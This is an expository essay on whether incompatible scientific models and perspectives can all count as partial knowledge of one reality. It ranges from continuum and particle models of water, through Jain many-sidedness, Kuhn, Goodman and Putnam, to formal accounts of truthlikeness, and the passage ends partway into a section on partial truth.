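# Whether incompatible perspectives can all be partial knowledge of one reality

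## Successful descriptions that cannot all be true

In the philosophy of science, the problem of inconsistent models arises because scientists often have several descriptions of one thing that each lead to accurate predictions but contradict each other. The descriptions cannot all be true, yet scientists seem to learn something about the thing from each. Philosophers disagree about whether all of them can count as partial knowledge of one reality and, if they can, which ordinary ideas of truth, knowledge or reality would have to change.

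### Water as a continuum and as particles

A common example is water. As the philosopher Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, describes it, physicists who want to explain how water flows, or how its waves travel, treat it as a continuous, incompressible medium. "Continuous" means that water fills every part of the space it occupies, however small the part. "Incompressible" means that squeezing water does not shrink it. From these assumptions, plus gravity, one can derive the speed of a wave in deep water:

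v = √(gλ / 2π)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and λ is the distance between crests. Crests 100 metres apart should travel at about 12.5 metres per second, and on the open sea they do. The derivation does not involve molecules.

To explain why a drop of dye spreads in a still glass of water, physicists instead treat the water as separate particles in constant random motion, which is faster when the water is warmer. The particles hit each dye molecule from all sides, so it wanders. Its average squared distance from the start, along any one direction, grows in proportion to the time: ⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt, where D depends on the dye, the liquid and the temperature. Spreading twice as far therefore takes four times as long. For a typical small dye molecule, D is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, so the dye takes a little over a day to spread one centimetre.

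The continuum and particle models cannot both be right about a cube of space inside the glass that is a hundredth of a nanometre on each side, much smaller than a water molecule. In the continuum model the cube is full of water, whereas in the particle model it holds a fragment of one molecule or nothing at all.

A model is a simplified description, equation or picture that people use to study something, and its target is the real thing or process that the model is about. A perspective is the set of instruments, concepts, models and aims from which a person or community describes something, so an engineer designing a breakwater and a chemist studying dyes approach water from different perspectives. Two descriptions are incompatible when they cannot both be true of the same thing in the same respect at the same time. So a pond can be ice in January and liquid in June without contradiction,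 and a coin can have a round face and a straight edge. These qualifications do not reconcile the two models of water, which both concern how the same water fills the same space at the same moment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* defines two models as inconsistent when they share a target and describe it in incompatible ways.

### Why scientists use descriptions they know to be false

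Chakravartty separates two ways in which a model can fall short of the full truth. In abstraction, the modeller leaves things out. In idealization, the modeller deliberately puts in something false, usually because the true description is too complicated to work with. Frigg and Hartmann (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, give the planets in classical mechanics as an example of a model that does both. The model describes the planets' positions over time and leaves out nearly everything else about them, which is abstraction. It also treats them as perfect spheres, which they are not. An idealization is false if taken literally, but an abstraction may be true as far as it goes.

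The continuum model of water is an idealization that physicists keep because a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, too many for anyone to follow. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) makes the stronger claim that scientists ought to neglect such detail even where they could include it, because too much information hides the patterns they are trying to understand. A complete list of molecular positions would, in a sense, contain the wave, but a reader would have a hard time finding it. If that is right, better computers would not make the continuum model unnecessary, and the question of what people know when they use it would remain.

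### Incomplete descriptions and distorted ones

Many descriptions differ without conflicting. One person can describe the front of a house and another the back, and both descriptions can be entirely true. Chakravartty compares this to the oath that witnesses swear in court, which lists the truth and the whole truth separately because a witness can tell the first without telling the second. If every pair of scientific models differed only in this way, scientists could add the descriptions together and there would be no philosophical problem.

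Maps are a less simple case, but still a harmless one. The Mercator projection gets the shapes of small regions right but inflates areas away from the equator. At latitude φ it stretches distances by 1/cos φ in every direction, and therefore areas by 1/cos² φ. At 60 degrees north, the latitude of Oslo and the southern tip of Greenland, land takes up four times as much paper as it would at the equator. Greenland looks about as large as Africa, which is really some fourteen times larger. The Peters projection gets relative areas right but distorts shapes. Near the equator it draws land twice as tall, relative to its width, as it should be, and at 60 degrees half as tall.

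If sizes and shapes are read straight off the paper, the two maps contradict each other about Greenland. A better cartographer couldn't remove the conflict, because a theorem of Carl Friedrich Gauss from 1827 implies that no flat map can get both areas and angles right everywhere. The conflict worries nobody, though, because surveyors have measured the Earth and the formulas above show exactly how each map distorts what they measured. Once each map is corrected by its own formula, the two agree. Chakravartty points out that even calling one map "better" at sizes assumes that the land has a size whichever map one uses.

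So a contradiction between two representations is harmless when people have independent knowledge of the target and can use it to explain why each representation looks as it does. Scientists do not always have such knowledge.

### The argument from knowledge to truth

Suppose that the models do make incompatible claims about their target. There is then a short argument that they cannot all give knowledge:

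1. If someone knows a claim, the claim is true.
2. Two incompatible claims cannot both be true.
3. Therefore, if someone knows one of two incompatible claims, nobody knows the other.

Suppose an engineer believes that water fills every part of the space it occupies, however small, and a chemist believes that some parts of that space contain no water. People can know only what is true, and these two beliefs cannot both be true, so at least one of the two people lacks knowledge. This holds even though they are different people who may never have met. The argument does not show which of them lacks knowledge, and it leaves open that both do.

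Philosophers express the first premise by calling knowledge factive, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true, whereas people can believe falsehoods. Ichikawa and Steup (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, report that most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accept the premise. They give the example that nobody could know that 84 is a prime number, however confident they were and however good their reasons, because it is not one.

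An obvious objection to the claim that knowledge requires truth is that physicists know Newtonian physics, which is, strictly speaking, false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* credit this objection to Nicholas Maxwell and answer that it confuses two senses of "know". A person can know a theory by being well acquainted with it, whether or not it is true, but knowing *that* something is so requires truth. The answer seems correct about the word, but it does not settle the scientific case. An engineer who uses the continuum model does appear to know *that* certain things are so, for instance that the next crest will arrive in about eight seconds. It is unclear how much of the model she has to know in order to know that.

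### Why success seems to support both models

The argument so far would be easy to accept if only one of the models were any good. Physicists would keep that one and drop the other, as astronomers dropped Ptolemy's model of the planets in favour of Copernicus's and its successors. The difficulty comes from a popular and rather sensible idea about evidence, which leads towards the opposite conclusion:

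1. When a model keeps yielding accurate predictions, people have good reason to think that it describes its target at least approximately as it is.
2. The continuum model and the particle model both keep yielding accurate predictions.
3. Therefore people have good reason to think that both describe water at least approximately as it is.

This is not yet a contradiction. A detective can have good evidence against each of two suspects when only one of them did it. But the detective expects further evidence to clear one of them. With water, further evidence keeps supporting the continuum model in the study of waves and the particle model in the study of diffusion, and scientists do not intend to give up either.

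Scientific realists take a theory's predictive success as a sign that it is at least approximately true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, they usually hold that the world exists independently of our minds, that scientists' claims about it are literally true or false, and that the best of these claims amount to knowledge, including claims about things too small to see. Their best-known argument comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle on any philosophy other than realism. If molecules did not exist, for example, it would be an astonishing coincidence that calculations about them came out right.

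The rival view is instrumentalism, which holds that models are tools for prediction and need not describe how things are. Incompatible models of water are no problem for an instrumentalist, because a model can be useful without being true.

Some critics of the realist argument object on statistical grounds that success is weaker evidence than it looks. Imagine a medical test that never misses a disease but wrongly gives a positive result to one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about a hundred healthy people will test positive for every person who is ill, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Similarly, if true models are rare among all the models scientists might have devised, most of the successful ones could be false. Nobody knows how rare true models are. John Worrall, a defender of realism, replies that the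 realist argument was never about probabilities of this sort, and the dispute continues. Incompatible models add to the objection in a way that does not depend on unknown proportions. If the continuum model and the particle model are both successful and contradict each other, then at least one successful model is false if taken literally.

Realists mostly grant this and reply that two incompatible claims can both be approximately true. If a woman is 170.4 centimetres tall, "she is 170 centimetres tall" and "she is 171 centimetres tall" are both false and both close. It is less obvious what could lie midway between a continuous medium and a collection of particles, but for water there is a good answer. A cube of water one micrometre wide contains about 3 × 10¹⁰ molecules, and the number varies from moment to moment by only about one part in a million. So the claim that water is almost perfectly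 smooth at the scale of a micrometre is true, and it follows from the particle model. Sea waves are vastly larger than a micrometre. The particle model therefore explains why the continuum model works for waves and where it would stop working, as the globe does for the maps.

That is reassuring about water, but it depends on physicists having a better description of it. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, presents the general problem as a dilemma. If exactly one of several models represents the target accurately, someone has to explain why scientists need the others. If there is no such model, and the models attribute essential but inconsistent properties to the target, the realist has a serious problem. Water falls under the first, easier case. The atomic nucleus is much harder for the realist, because physicists use more than two dozen models of it, most of them incompatible with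 one another.

### The ways out

Everyone who wants to escape the problem has to give up or weaken a premise in one of the two arguments, or else deny that the models make incompatible claims in the first place. Philosophers have tried all of these, and most of their answers fall under one of eight headings:

- Only one description is right, so water consists of molecules and the continuum model is a convenient fiction that happens to predict well.
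- None of the descriptions is knowledge of how things are, as instrumentalists hold, and accurate prediction is all that anyone should ask of a model.
- Each description contains a true part, which is responsible for its successful predictions, and the contradictions arise only between parts that nobody has reason to believe.
- Each model describes a different relation or disposition of the target (a disposition is a property of behaving in a certain way under certain conditions, such as solubility), and so, for Chakravartty, water is something that behaves like a continuous medium in some circumstances and not in others.
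- Truth depends on perspective, as Ronald Giere argued in 2006, which means that a claim can be true from one perspective without being true from another.
- Some models are a way of finding out what is possible rather than of describing what is actual, which is Massimi's own proposal, and incompatible possibilities do not contradict each other.
- Knowledge tolerates approximation, so that a claim can count as known when it is accurate enough for the purpose, much as a map can, which is the comparison that Teller (2009) draws.
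- Reality itself is not one consistent whole, and water really is both continuous and not continuous, although Chakravartty doubts that anyone can make sense of a world like that.

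## Early answers, from Jain logic to Putnam

An early and unusually detailed answer came from the Jains, followers of an Indian religion whose last great teacher, Mahāvīra, lived around the sixth century BCE. In one Jain scripture, a disciple asks a monk named Jamāli whether the world is eternal, and Jamāli cannot answer. Mahāvīra says that the world is eternal, because it has always existed and always will, and also that it is not eternal, because it alternates between decline and progress.

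Later Jain philosophers built this way of answering into a doctrine called *anekāntavāda*, or many-sidedness. They held that everything that exists both lasts and changes. Before a potter makes a pot, for example, the pot exists as clay but not yet as something with a pot's shape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jaina Philosophy* (2023), the Jains were realists. They thought that people can describe a thing in several ways because it has several sides, whether or not anyone describes it.

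On this view, the usual mistake is to exclude other descriptions. Balcerowicz (2003), in *Some Remarks on the Naya Method*, sets out three ways of claiming that a thing exists. The most careful is to say that it exists "in a certain sense". Saying simply that it exists is also acceptable, because this does not exclude other descriptions. Saying that it exists and is nothing but existent is a mistake. The Jains compared people who make this mistake to the blind men in an Indian story, each of whom touches one part of an elephant and takes it for the whole animal. They thought rival schools of philosophy made the same mistake. The Advaita Vedānta school had noticed the unity of things and the Buddhists had noticed their constant change, but each denied what the other saw.

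### The seven forms

The careful way of speaking uses the Sanskrit word *syāt*. Literally it means "perhaps it is", but as Ganeri (2002), in *Jaina Logic and the Philosophical Basis of Pluralism*, explains, Jain logicians did not use it to express doubt. They used it to mean "from a certain standpoint" or "in some respect". The twelfth-century logician Vādideva Sūri listed seven kinds of statement that a speaker can make with it about any object and property, here using existence as the property:

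| | Statement | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In some respect, it exists. | Asserts |
| 2 | In some respect, it does not exist. | Denies |
| 3 | In some respect it exists, and in some respect it does not. | Asserts, then denies |
| 4 | In some respect, it is inexpressible. | Asserts and denies at once |
| 5 | In some respect it exists, and in some respect it is inexpressible. | Combines 1 and 4 |
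| 6 | In some respect it does not exist, and in some respect it is inexpressible. | Combines 2 and 4 |
| 7 | In some respect it exists, in some respect it does not, and in some respect it is inexpressible. | Combines 1, 2 and 4 |

Jain logic has seven possible answers because there are three basic ones (it exists, it does not, it is inexpressible) and 2³ − 1 = 7 ways to choose at least one of them.

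The third form looks like a contradiction until the speaker specifies the respects. Balcerowicz takes an example from Jain texts in which a pot exists as a clay thing but not as a water thing, in the city of Pāṭaliputra but not in Kānyakubja, in autumn but not in spring, and as a black thing but not as a red one. The two statements in each pair are compatible because they concern different respects.

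Scholars disagree about the fourth form. Asserting and denying the same thing at once seems contradictory, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. A logic in which this does not follow is called paraconsistent. Several modern scholars, including Bimal Krishna Matilal, have taken the fourth form to mean that a statement is both true and false from some standpoint. Ganeri objects that the seven forms would then reduce to fewer. Anyone who can assert from one standpoint both that the pot exists and that it does not can already assert from that standpoint that it exists, so the fifth form adds nothing to the fourth.

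Ganeri proposes instead that a statement is inexpressible when some standpoint gives no reason either to assert it or to deny it. Physics, for example, gives no reason to think either that happiness is a virtue or that it isn't. On this reading, all seven forms are distinct and every standpoint is consistent. He finds support in the Jain logician Prabhācandra, who wrote that "inexpressible" means that one cannot say whether "true" or "false" applies. But Ganeri admits that Vādideva Sūri's phrase about simultaneous assertion and denial more naturally suggests the contradictory reading.

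The logician Graham Priest reads the sevenfold scheme as contradictory. *The Catuṣkoṭi, the Saptabhaṇgī, and “Non-Classical” Logic* gives it as an example of a position that clearly violates the principle of non-contradiction. In *Buddhist and Jain Logic*, Priest (2019) lets a statement have one or more of three values (true, false and a third value), which gives seven possibilities. If a statement A is both true and false, so is its negation. If an unrelated statement B has only the value false, then A and not-A both have the value true and B does not, so B does not follow from them. This proves that the logic is paraconsistent. It does not prove that the Jains believed in contradictions, because the values could just as well mean "true from one standpoint" and "false from another", in which case A is no more contradictory than the statements about the pot.

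Schang (2013), in *A One-Valued Logic for Non-One-Sidedness*, does without a third truth value by treating each form as a list of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether one can assert the statement, whether one can deny it and whether it is inexpressible. Of the eight possible lists, he excludes the one with three noes. Schang also reports that Balcerowicz distrusts all these formal versions because they risk reading modern concepts into texts that did not allow for them. That warning seems fair for the fourth form, on which the texts themselves differ. For the other statements about existence and non-existence, the Jains' own examples favour the readings that remove the contradiction.

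In an essay in *Jaina Theory of Multiple Facets of Reality and Truth*, Matilal answers a critic who argues that anyone who changes the respect has changed the statement, so nobody has affirmed and denied the same thing and the doctrine is no longer about opposites. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti objected that if everything is in some sense everything else, then a camel is, as Balcerowicz translates him, "in a certain sense, yoghurt", and a man told to eat yoghurt might eat the camel. The Jains could reply that a thing exists with respect to its own substance, place, time and state and not with respect to those of other things, so a camel is not yoghurt. But this reply works only when speakers name the respect they have in mind, because "in some respect" on its own excludes very little.

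The Jains also needed some reason to think that the partial views fit together. For the two maps of Greenland, the reason is that surveyors have measured the Earth. Balcerowicz explains that for the Jains, omniscience finally guarantees that truth exists and that people can know it, and they believed that Mahāvīra and a few others had attained omniscience. Someone who does not share that belief has only the partial views. The Jains also did not count their own doctrine as one more partial view. According to Soni (1998), in *Manifoldness, Jaina theory of*, they defended it as vehemently as other schools defended theirs.

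### Leibniz's town and Nietzsche's eyes

In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, Leibniz compared the universe to a town that looks like a different town from each direction. In the same way, he wrote, there seem to be as many universes as there are monads (the simple, mind-like substances that he thought make up reality), but these are only perspectives on a single universe.

The comparison assumes that the town has a definite layout before anyone looks at it. Someone with a street plan could work out what each visitor will see, and no two visitors would really contradict each other. Leibniz's town therefore illustrates descriptions that are merely incomplete, but it fits the two models of water poorly. It also differs from his own universe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, that universe ultimately contains only God and monads, and space itself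 is an illusion. Each monad mirrors the others, rather as if the town consisted of its visitors, and their views agree because God arranged this from the start.

Friedrich Nietzsche wanted an account of perspectives that did not rely on God. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) he wrote that all seeing and knowing is perspectival, and that the more eyes and feelings people bring to a matter, the more complete their idea of it will be. He thought objectivity consisted in this. Anderson (2024) takes Nietzsche to rule out any absolute, value-free representation, in science as much as in morality.

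Nietzsche assumes that all the eyes are on the same matter, since otherwise using more of them could not make our idea of it more complete, but he does not assume that anybody could look at it without eyes and check the result. His claim is plausible when a second eye notices what the first one missed. When the second contradicts the first, people have to decide which to trust or find a way to reconcile them, and Nietzsche's advice to use more eyes gives them no rule for doing so.

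### Kuhn and Goodman on different worlds

Niels Bohr argued from 1927 that physicists need both wave and particle descriptions of light and matter. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued more generally that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions to problems. In a revolution, they replace one paradigm with another. Kuhn wrote that the world does not change when the paradigm does, but that scientists afterwards work in a different world.

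One of Kuhn's examples is the planet Uranus. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times where Uranus must have been. In 1781 William Herschel saw through a better telescope that the object had a disc, and announced that it was a comet. Astronomers concluded that it was a planet only after failing for months to fit a comet's orbit to it. Kuhn suggested that this change of outlook helped them find many small planets after 1801, with instruments no better than before.

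The word "mass" is another example. In Newton's theory mass is conserved, but in Einstein's it can turn into energy. Kuhn concluded that the word refers to different quantities in the two theories, and that Newton's theory is therefore not simply a special case of Einstein's.

How much of this one accepts depends on how literally one takes "a different world". The story of Uranus is good evidence that scientists' expectations affect what they notice and how they classify it. It is no evidence that the sky changed in 1781, and Kuhn can tell the story only by assuming that the earlier astronomers were looking at Uranus. On a less literal reading, there is one world, and scientists divide it up in different ways over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ronald Giere later likened Kuhn to a perspectival realist.

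The American philosopher Nelson Goodman accepted the stronger conclusion. *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) begins with the statements that the sun always moves and that the sun never moves, which he considered both true and in conflict. One could try to reconcile them by saying that the sun moves relative to the Earth but not relative to itself, which is how the Jains treated the pot. Goodman answered that these relative statements are about frames of reference (the standpoints from which people measure motion) more than about the world, and that nobody can say how things are apart from every frame. He concluded that conflicting true descriptions, if they are true of anything, are true of different worlds, which people make by describing them.

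Goodman supported his answer with a comparison from history. Suppose one historian writes that the kings of Sparta had two votes and another writes that they had one. If we attribute each claim to its historian, both are true and they no longer conflict. But the claims are then about what the historians wrote, not about Sparta's kings.

A physicist who knows how the sun moves in one frame, and how the frames move relative to each other, can calculate how it moves in the other, whereas nobody could calculate the number of votes in one historian's book from the number in the other's. In a frame that turns with the Earth, the sun travels around a circle of about 940 million kilometres every day, at some 10,900 kilometres per second. In a frame fixed to the sun, its speed is zero. The distance between the sun and the Earth at every moment is the same in both frames, and so is whether the two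 ever collide. The obvious conclusion is that motion is a relation between things, and that "the sun moves" is incomplete in the way that "Oslo is north" is. Goodman is right that nobody can state the sun's speed without a frame, but it doesn't follow that there are two suns or two worlds.

### Putnam's three objects or seven

Hilary Putnam turned against a strong form of realism soon after he made the miracle argument. This form holds that the world consists of a fixed collection of mind-independent objects and that it has exactly one true and complete description. His best-known example against it comes from *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987).

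Imagine a tiny world that contains just three individuals, a, b and c, none of which has any parts. How many objects does it contain? One answer is three. But some Polish logicians held that any two or more things make up a further object, their sum, however scattered the things are. By this count the world contains:

- the individuals a, b and c,
- the sums a+b, a+c and b+c,
- the sum a+b+c.

That makes seven objects, by the same arithmetic as for the Jain forms. Counted this way, a world of ten individuals would contain 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 objects.

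Putnam argued that no fact about the tiny world makes one count right and the other wrong. No experiment could decide between them, and neither person has overlooked anything. If the world came already divided into objects, there would be a right answer to how many it contained. Putnam concluded that there is no right answer until somebody chooses how to use the words "object" and "exist", and he called this conceptual relativity. He thought that answers could be right or wrong once that choice was made. If a person chooses to count sums, seven is right and eight is wrong, whatever anybody prefers.

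A realist may reply that the world is like dough, and that the two ways of counting are cookie cutters that divide the same dough differently. Putnam responded by asking what the parts of the dough are. If the realist answers "a, b, c and all their sums", they have adopted the second way of counting, and if they answer "only a, b and c", they have adopted the first. Any description of the uncut dough already uses one of the cutters, so Putnam thought that no description belongs to the world independently of how we choose to describe it.

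### Davidson's objection and the meaning of "object"

Donald Davidson had already attacked the idea behind such arguments in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A conceptual scheme is supposedly a way of organising experience, and two people supposedly have different schemes when neither can translate the other's language into their own. Davidson argued that nobody could have good evidence of such a difference. If we can translate nothing that some creatures utter, we have no reason to think they are speaking, let alone describing the world truly in terms we cannot grasp. If we can translate most of it, we have done so by assuming they share most of our beliefs, and the remaining differences are small.

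Davidson gave an example of such a difference. A ketch and a yawl are both two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. If a friend watches a ketch go by and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word for what other people call a ketch. When his other remarks suggest that he can see the mast well, we conclude that he uses the word differently. He made a similar point about Kuhn, who explained clearly, in modern English, how things looked to scientists before a revolution.

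The same treatment works for Putnam's world. The person who counts three can express everything the other says by talking about selections of individuals. "There are seven objects" becomes "there are seven ways to select one or more individuals", which the first person accepts. In the other direction, "there are three objects" becomes "there are three objects without parts", and the person who counts seven agrees. After translation, they no longer disagree. They seem to use "object" differently, as the friend does with "yawl".

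Putnam knew that such translations exist and thought they supported him. Ordinary words like "yawl" can have two uses, and he held that even "object" and "exist", which are among the most basic words in logic, have many uses, none of which is privileged. Some metaphysicians disagree. David Lewis, for instance, thought that any things whatever have a sum and that this is simply a fact about what exists. If he is right, the world of three individuals contains seven objects, and anyone who denies this while using "object" in the same sense is wrong.

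Whichever of them is right, the example does not contain two incompatible truths. If both people use "object" in the same sense, their counts conflict and at most one is true. If they use it in different senses, both counts can be true, but they do not conflict. This leaves intact Putnam's claim that the world does not force people to use one sense of "object" rather than the other. That claim threatens the idea of a single privileged description, but it no more threatens the idea of one reality than the existence of both metres and feet does.

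The example is also an unreliable guide to science, because successful models that conflict can seldom be translated into each other. The particle model of water predicts that a tiny speck of dust in still water will jitter, the continuum model predicts that it won't, and a good microscope shows that it does. In the example, no such observation could favour a count of three objects over a count of seven.

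## Formal accounts of partial truth and contained contradiction, 1948 to today

Realists often describe a false but successful theory as "approximately true" or "partly true". Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and logicians have tried to define these phrases precisely enough to prove things about them. Some measured how far a false theory is from the truth, and others looked for a true part inside it. Logicians also worked out how to reason from contradictory assumptions without being able to derive any conclusion at all from them.

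### Popper's definition and why it failed

Karl Popper thought that scientists' theories were probably all false and that science made progress anyway. This makes sense only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others, and some do seem to be. The solar system has eight planets, so someone who believes it has nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who believes it has nine billion. Philosophers use the term "truthlikeness" for closeness to the whole truth.

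In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth based on the logical consequences of theories. Theory X is closer to the truth than theory Y if X has every true consequence that Y has, Y has every false consequence that X has, and their consequences are not all the same.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition of truthlikeness, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) set out the proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*.

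- Suppose X adds a truth t that does not follow from Y. Then "t and f" follows from X and is false. It does not follow from Y, because t would then follow from Y too. So X has also added a falsehood.
- Suppose X drops a falsehood g that follows from Y. Then "if f then g" follows from Y, and it is true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true. It does not follow from X, because X implies f and would then imply g as well. So X has also dropped a truth.

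The number of planets, which is eight, shows how this happens. The true statement that there are fewer than a thousand planets follows from "nine" but not from "nine billion". The false statement that there are more than eight follows from both. Combining them gives the statement that there are more than eight and fewer than a thousand, which is false and follows only from "nine". By Popper's definition, the better theory therefore has a false consequence that the worse one lacks.

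Popper considered comparing theories by their true consequences alone. By that measure, any addition to a false theory improves it, even an absurd one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

*Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude* (Fine 2019) defends Popper's original idea as a Pareto criterion, the kind economists use when they call one outcome better than another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This makes Popper's idea reasonable, but the theorem that it cannot rank one false theory above another still holds, so anyone who wants such a ranking needs something more.

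### Counting errors

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen suggested comparing the situation a theory describes with the actual one. Tichý's example described weather only as hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which gives eight possible combinations. The simplest measure of a theory's distance from the truth is the number of these features it gets wrong.

Suppose the truth is that it is hot, rainy and windy, and that three people hold three theories:

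| Theory | Weather according to the theory | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | hot, rainy, still | 1 (wind) |
| B | hot, dry, windy | 1 (rain) |
| C | cold, rainy, windy | 1 (heat) |

A and B are incompatible because they conflict about both rain and wind, yet they are equally close to the truth. So it is coherent to claim that two incompatible theories are both nearly right. By this measure, each is much closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still", which has three errors.

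Even the claims that rival theories share can be false. A and B both imply that it is hot, which is true, but they also both imply that exactly one of rain and wind is occurring, which is false. If we add C, the shared claims still include a falsehood, because all three theories imply that the weather has exactly two of the three features. A realist who believed only what all the successful theories had in common would therefore still believe something false.

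A majority vote on each feature does better. Two of the three theories imply heat, two imply rain and two imply wind, so the vote gives hot, rainy and windy, which is the whole truth. This works because each theory is right about most features and the theories make their errors on different features. If the three theories had been "cold, dry, windy", "hot, dry, still" and "cold, rainy, still", each with two errors, the vote would have given cold, dry and still, which is wrong on all three features.

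Logicians have generalized this into a theory of belief merging. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* extends Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem and proves that merging reliable people's beliefs identifies the truth in the limit as the number of people grows. In *Truth approximation, belief merging, and peer disagreement*, Cevolani (2014) proves results about when merging brings a group closer to the truth, and concludes that some diversity of opinion helps. Scientists who average real models depend on similar conditions, which are harder to check outside a toy example.

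Philosophers disagree about how to measure the distance from the truth of a theory that leaves some questions open. One proposal is to average the errors over all the situations that the theory allows. On this measure, adding a truth to a false theory can take it further from the truth. Suppose someone believes that the solar system has either 7 or 100 planets. The true number is 8, so the errors are 1 and 92, and the average is 46.5. If the person then learns, correctly, that there are more than seven, only 100 is left and the average rises to 92.

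Others prefer formulas on which a true theory always improves when it becomes more informative. Nobody has found a formula that satisfies everyone. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that combining a strict version of the similarity approach with the demands of its rivals makes truthlikeness trivial, as it was under Popper's definition.

A more practical worry is that people can't count a theory's errors unless they already know the truth. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposes using probabilities to estimate the number. If a forecaster thinks that heat is 90 per cent likely, rain 80 per cent and wind 70 per cent, she should expect theory A to contain 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0 errors, B 1.2 and C 1.4. This gives her a reason to prefer A to B, although she thinks both are probably false. Similarly, a physicist can be certain that the continuum model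 of water is false and still have good grounds for thinking it is close to the truth about waves.

However close A is to the truth, someone who believes all of it falsely believes that the air is still, and so does not know that A is true. But they may know that A is close to the truth. The philosopher Alexander Bird gives this answer in the case of scientific progress, and *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem* (Dellsén and Norton, 2025) examines it.

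### Miller's change of vocabulary

Miller also found a problem for the similarity approach, and it bears directly on whether closeness to the truth depends on perspective. He introduced two new words for the weather. It is "minnesotan" when it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" when it is either both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new words are enough to describe all eight kinds of weather. But the number of errors changes:

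| | In the old words | In the new words | Old errors | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 | 0 |
| A | hot, rainy, still | hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 | 1 |
| B | hot, dry, windy | hot, not minnesotan, arizonan | 1 | 1 |
| C | cold, rainy, windy | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| D | cold, dry, still | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 3 | 1 |

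Theory C was as good as A and B but is now wrong about everything, while D was wrong about everything but now has one error.

The majority vote changes too. In the new words, A, B and C together give hot, not minnesotan and not arizonan, which translates back to hot, dry and still. That result has two errors, and none of the three people believed it. In the original words, the same theories and voting rule gave the whole truth.

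The two vocabularies are logically on a par. Miller defined "minnesotan" from the ordinary weather words, but someone who grew up with his words could define "rainy" as "either both hot and minnesotan or neither" and call "rainy" the artificial word.

Some philosophers answer that some properties are more natural than others. Rain fills a bucket at any temperature, whereas hot rain and cold drought, the two kinds of minnesotan weather, have no obvious effect in common. This seems right about the weather, but physicists often have more than one respectable vocabulary. They can describe a moving ball by its mass and velocity or by its mass and momentum (mass times velocity), and nobody thinks that velocity or momentum is a made-up property. Suppose a ball has a mass of 2 kilograms and moves at 3 metres per second, so that its momentum is 6. Ann and Ben both think its mass is 3 kilograms, but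 Ann thinks it moves at 2 metres per second and Ben thinks it moves at 3. If we count errors in mass and velocity, Ann has two and Ben has one. If we count errors in mass and momentum, Ann has one and Ben has two, because his figures give a momentum of 9.

Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. In the old vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one feature, but their supposed translations differ in three. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which others are closest to it, the translations must be wrong. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, also rejects Miller's demand that rankings survive translation, and Kit Fine has recently defended a similar reply. But on this view, speakers of the two vocabularies can no longer compare their theories, even of the same weather. This is a strange result,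 because the notion was supposed to help realists explain progress.

A, B, C and D are false in both vocabularies, but how close each is to the truth can change with the vocabulary unless some features matter more than others. People who call two incompatible theories equally close to the truth therefore have to say which features they are counting, and that choice is part of a perspective.

*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (Romero 2026), the latest proposal, grades a theory between 0 and 1 by breaking it into elementary claims, comparing each with the measurements and averaging the scores. Earlier accounts of partial truth combined claims two at a time, so the score could depend on the order. Suppose the claims about heat and rain score 1 and the claim about wind scores 0. Averaging heat with rain, and then the result with wind, gives ½. Averaging rain with wind, and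 then the result with heat, gives ¾. Romero avoids this by fixing the list of elementary claims and averaging them all at once, which gives ⅔.

Romero also gives more weight to claims that are more relevant to the problem. A sailor might give wind twice the weight of heat or rain, so A scores ½ and B scores ¾. A farmer who gives rain double weight gets the opposite scores. The sailor and the farmer can agree about every fact and still rank the theories differently. Romero offers no unique way to choose the weights or the list of claims, and treats a change in either as a different assessment. Miller's argument therefore still applies, because C scores ⅔ on one list of claims and 0 on the other.

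### Statements that the evidence leaves open

In 1986, Irene Mikenberg, Newton da Costa and Rolando Chuaqui asked whether a theory could be true, given what people know so far, rather than how far it is from the truth. Da Costa and Steven French developed this approach in *Science and Partial Truth* (2003).

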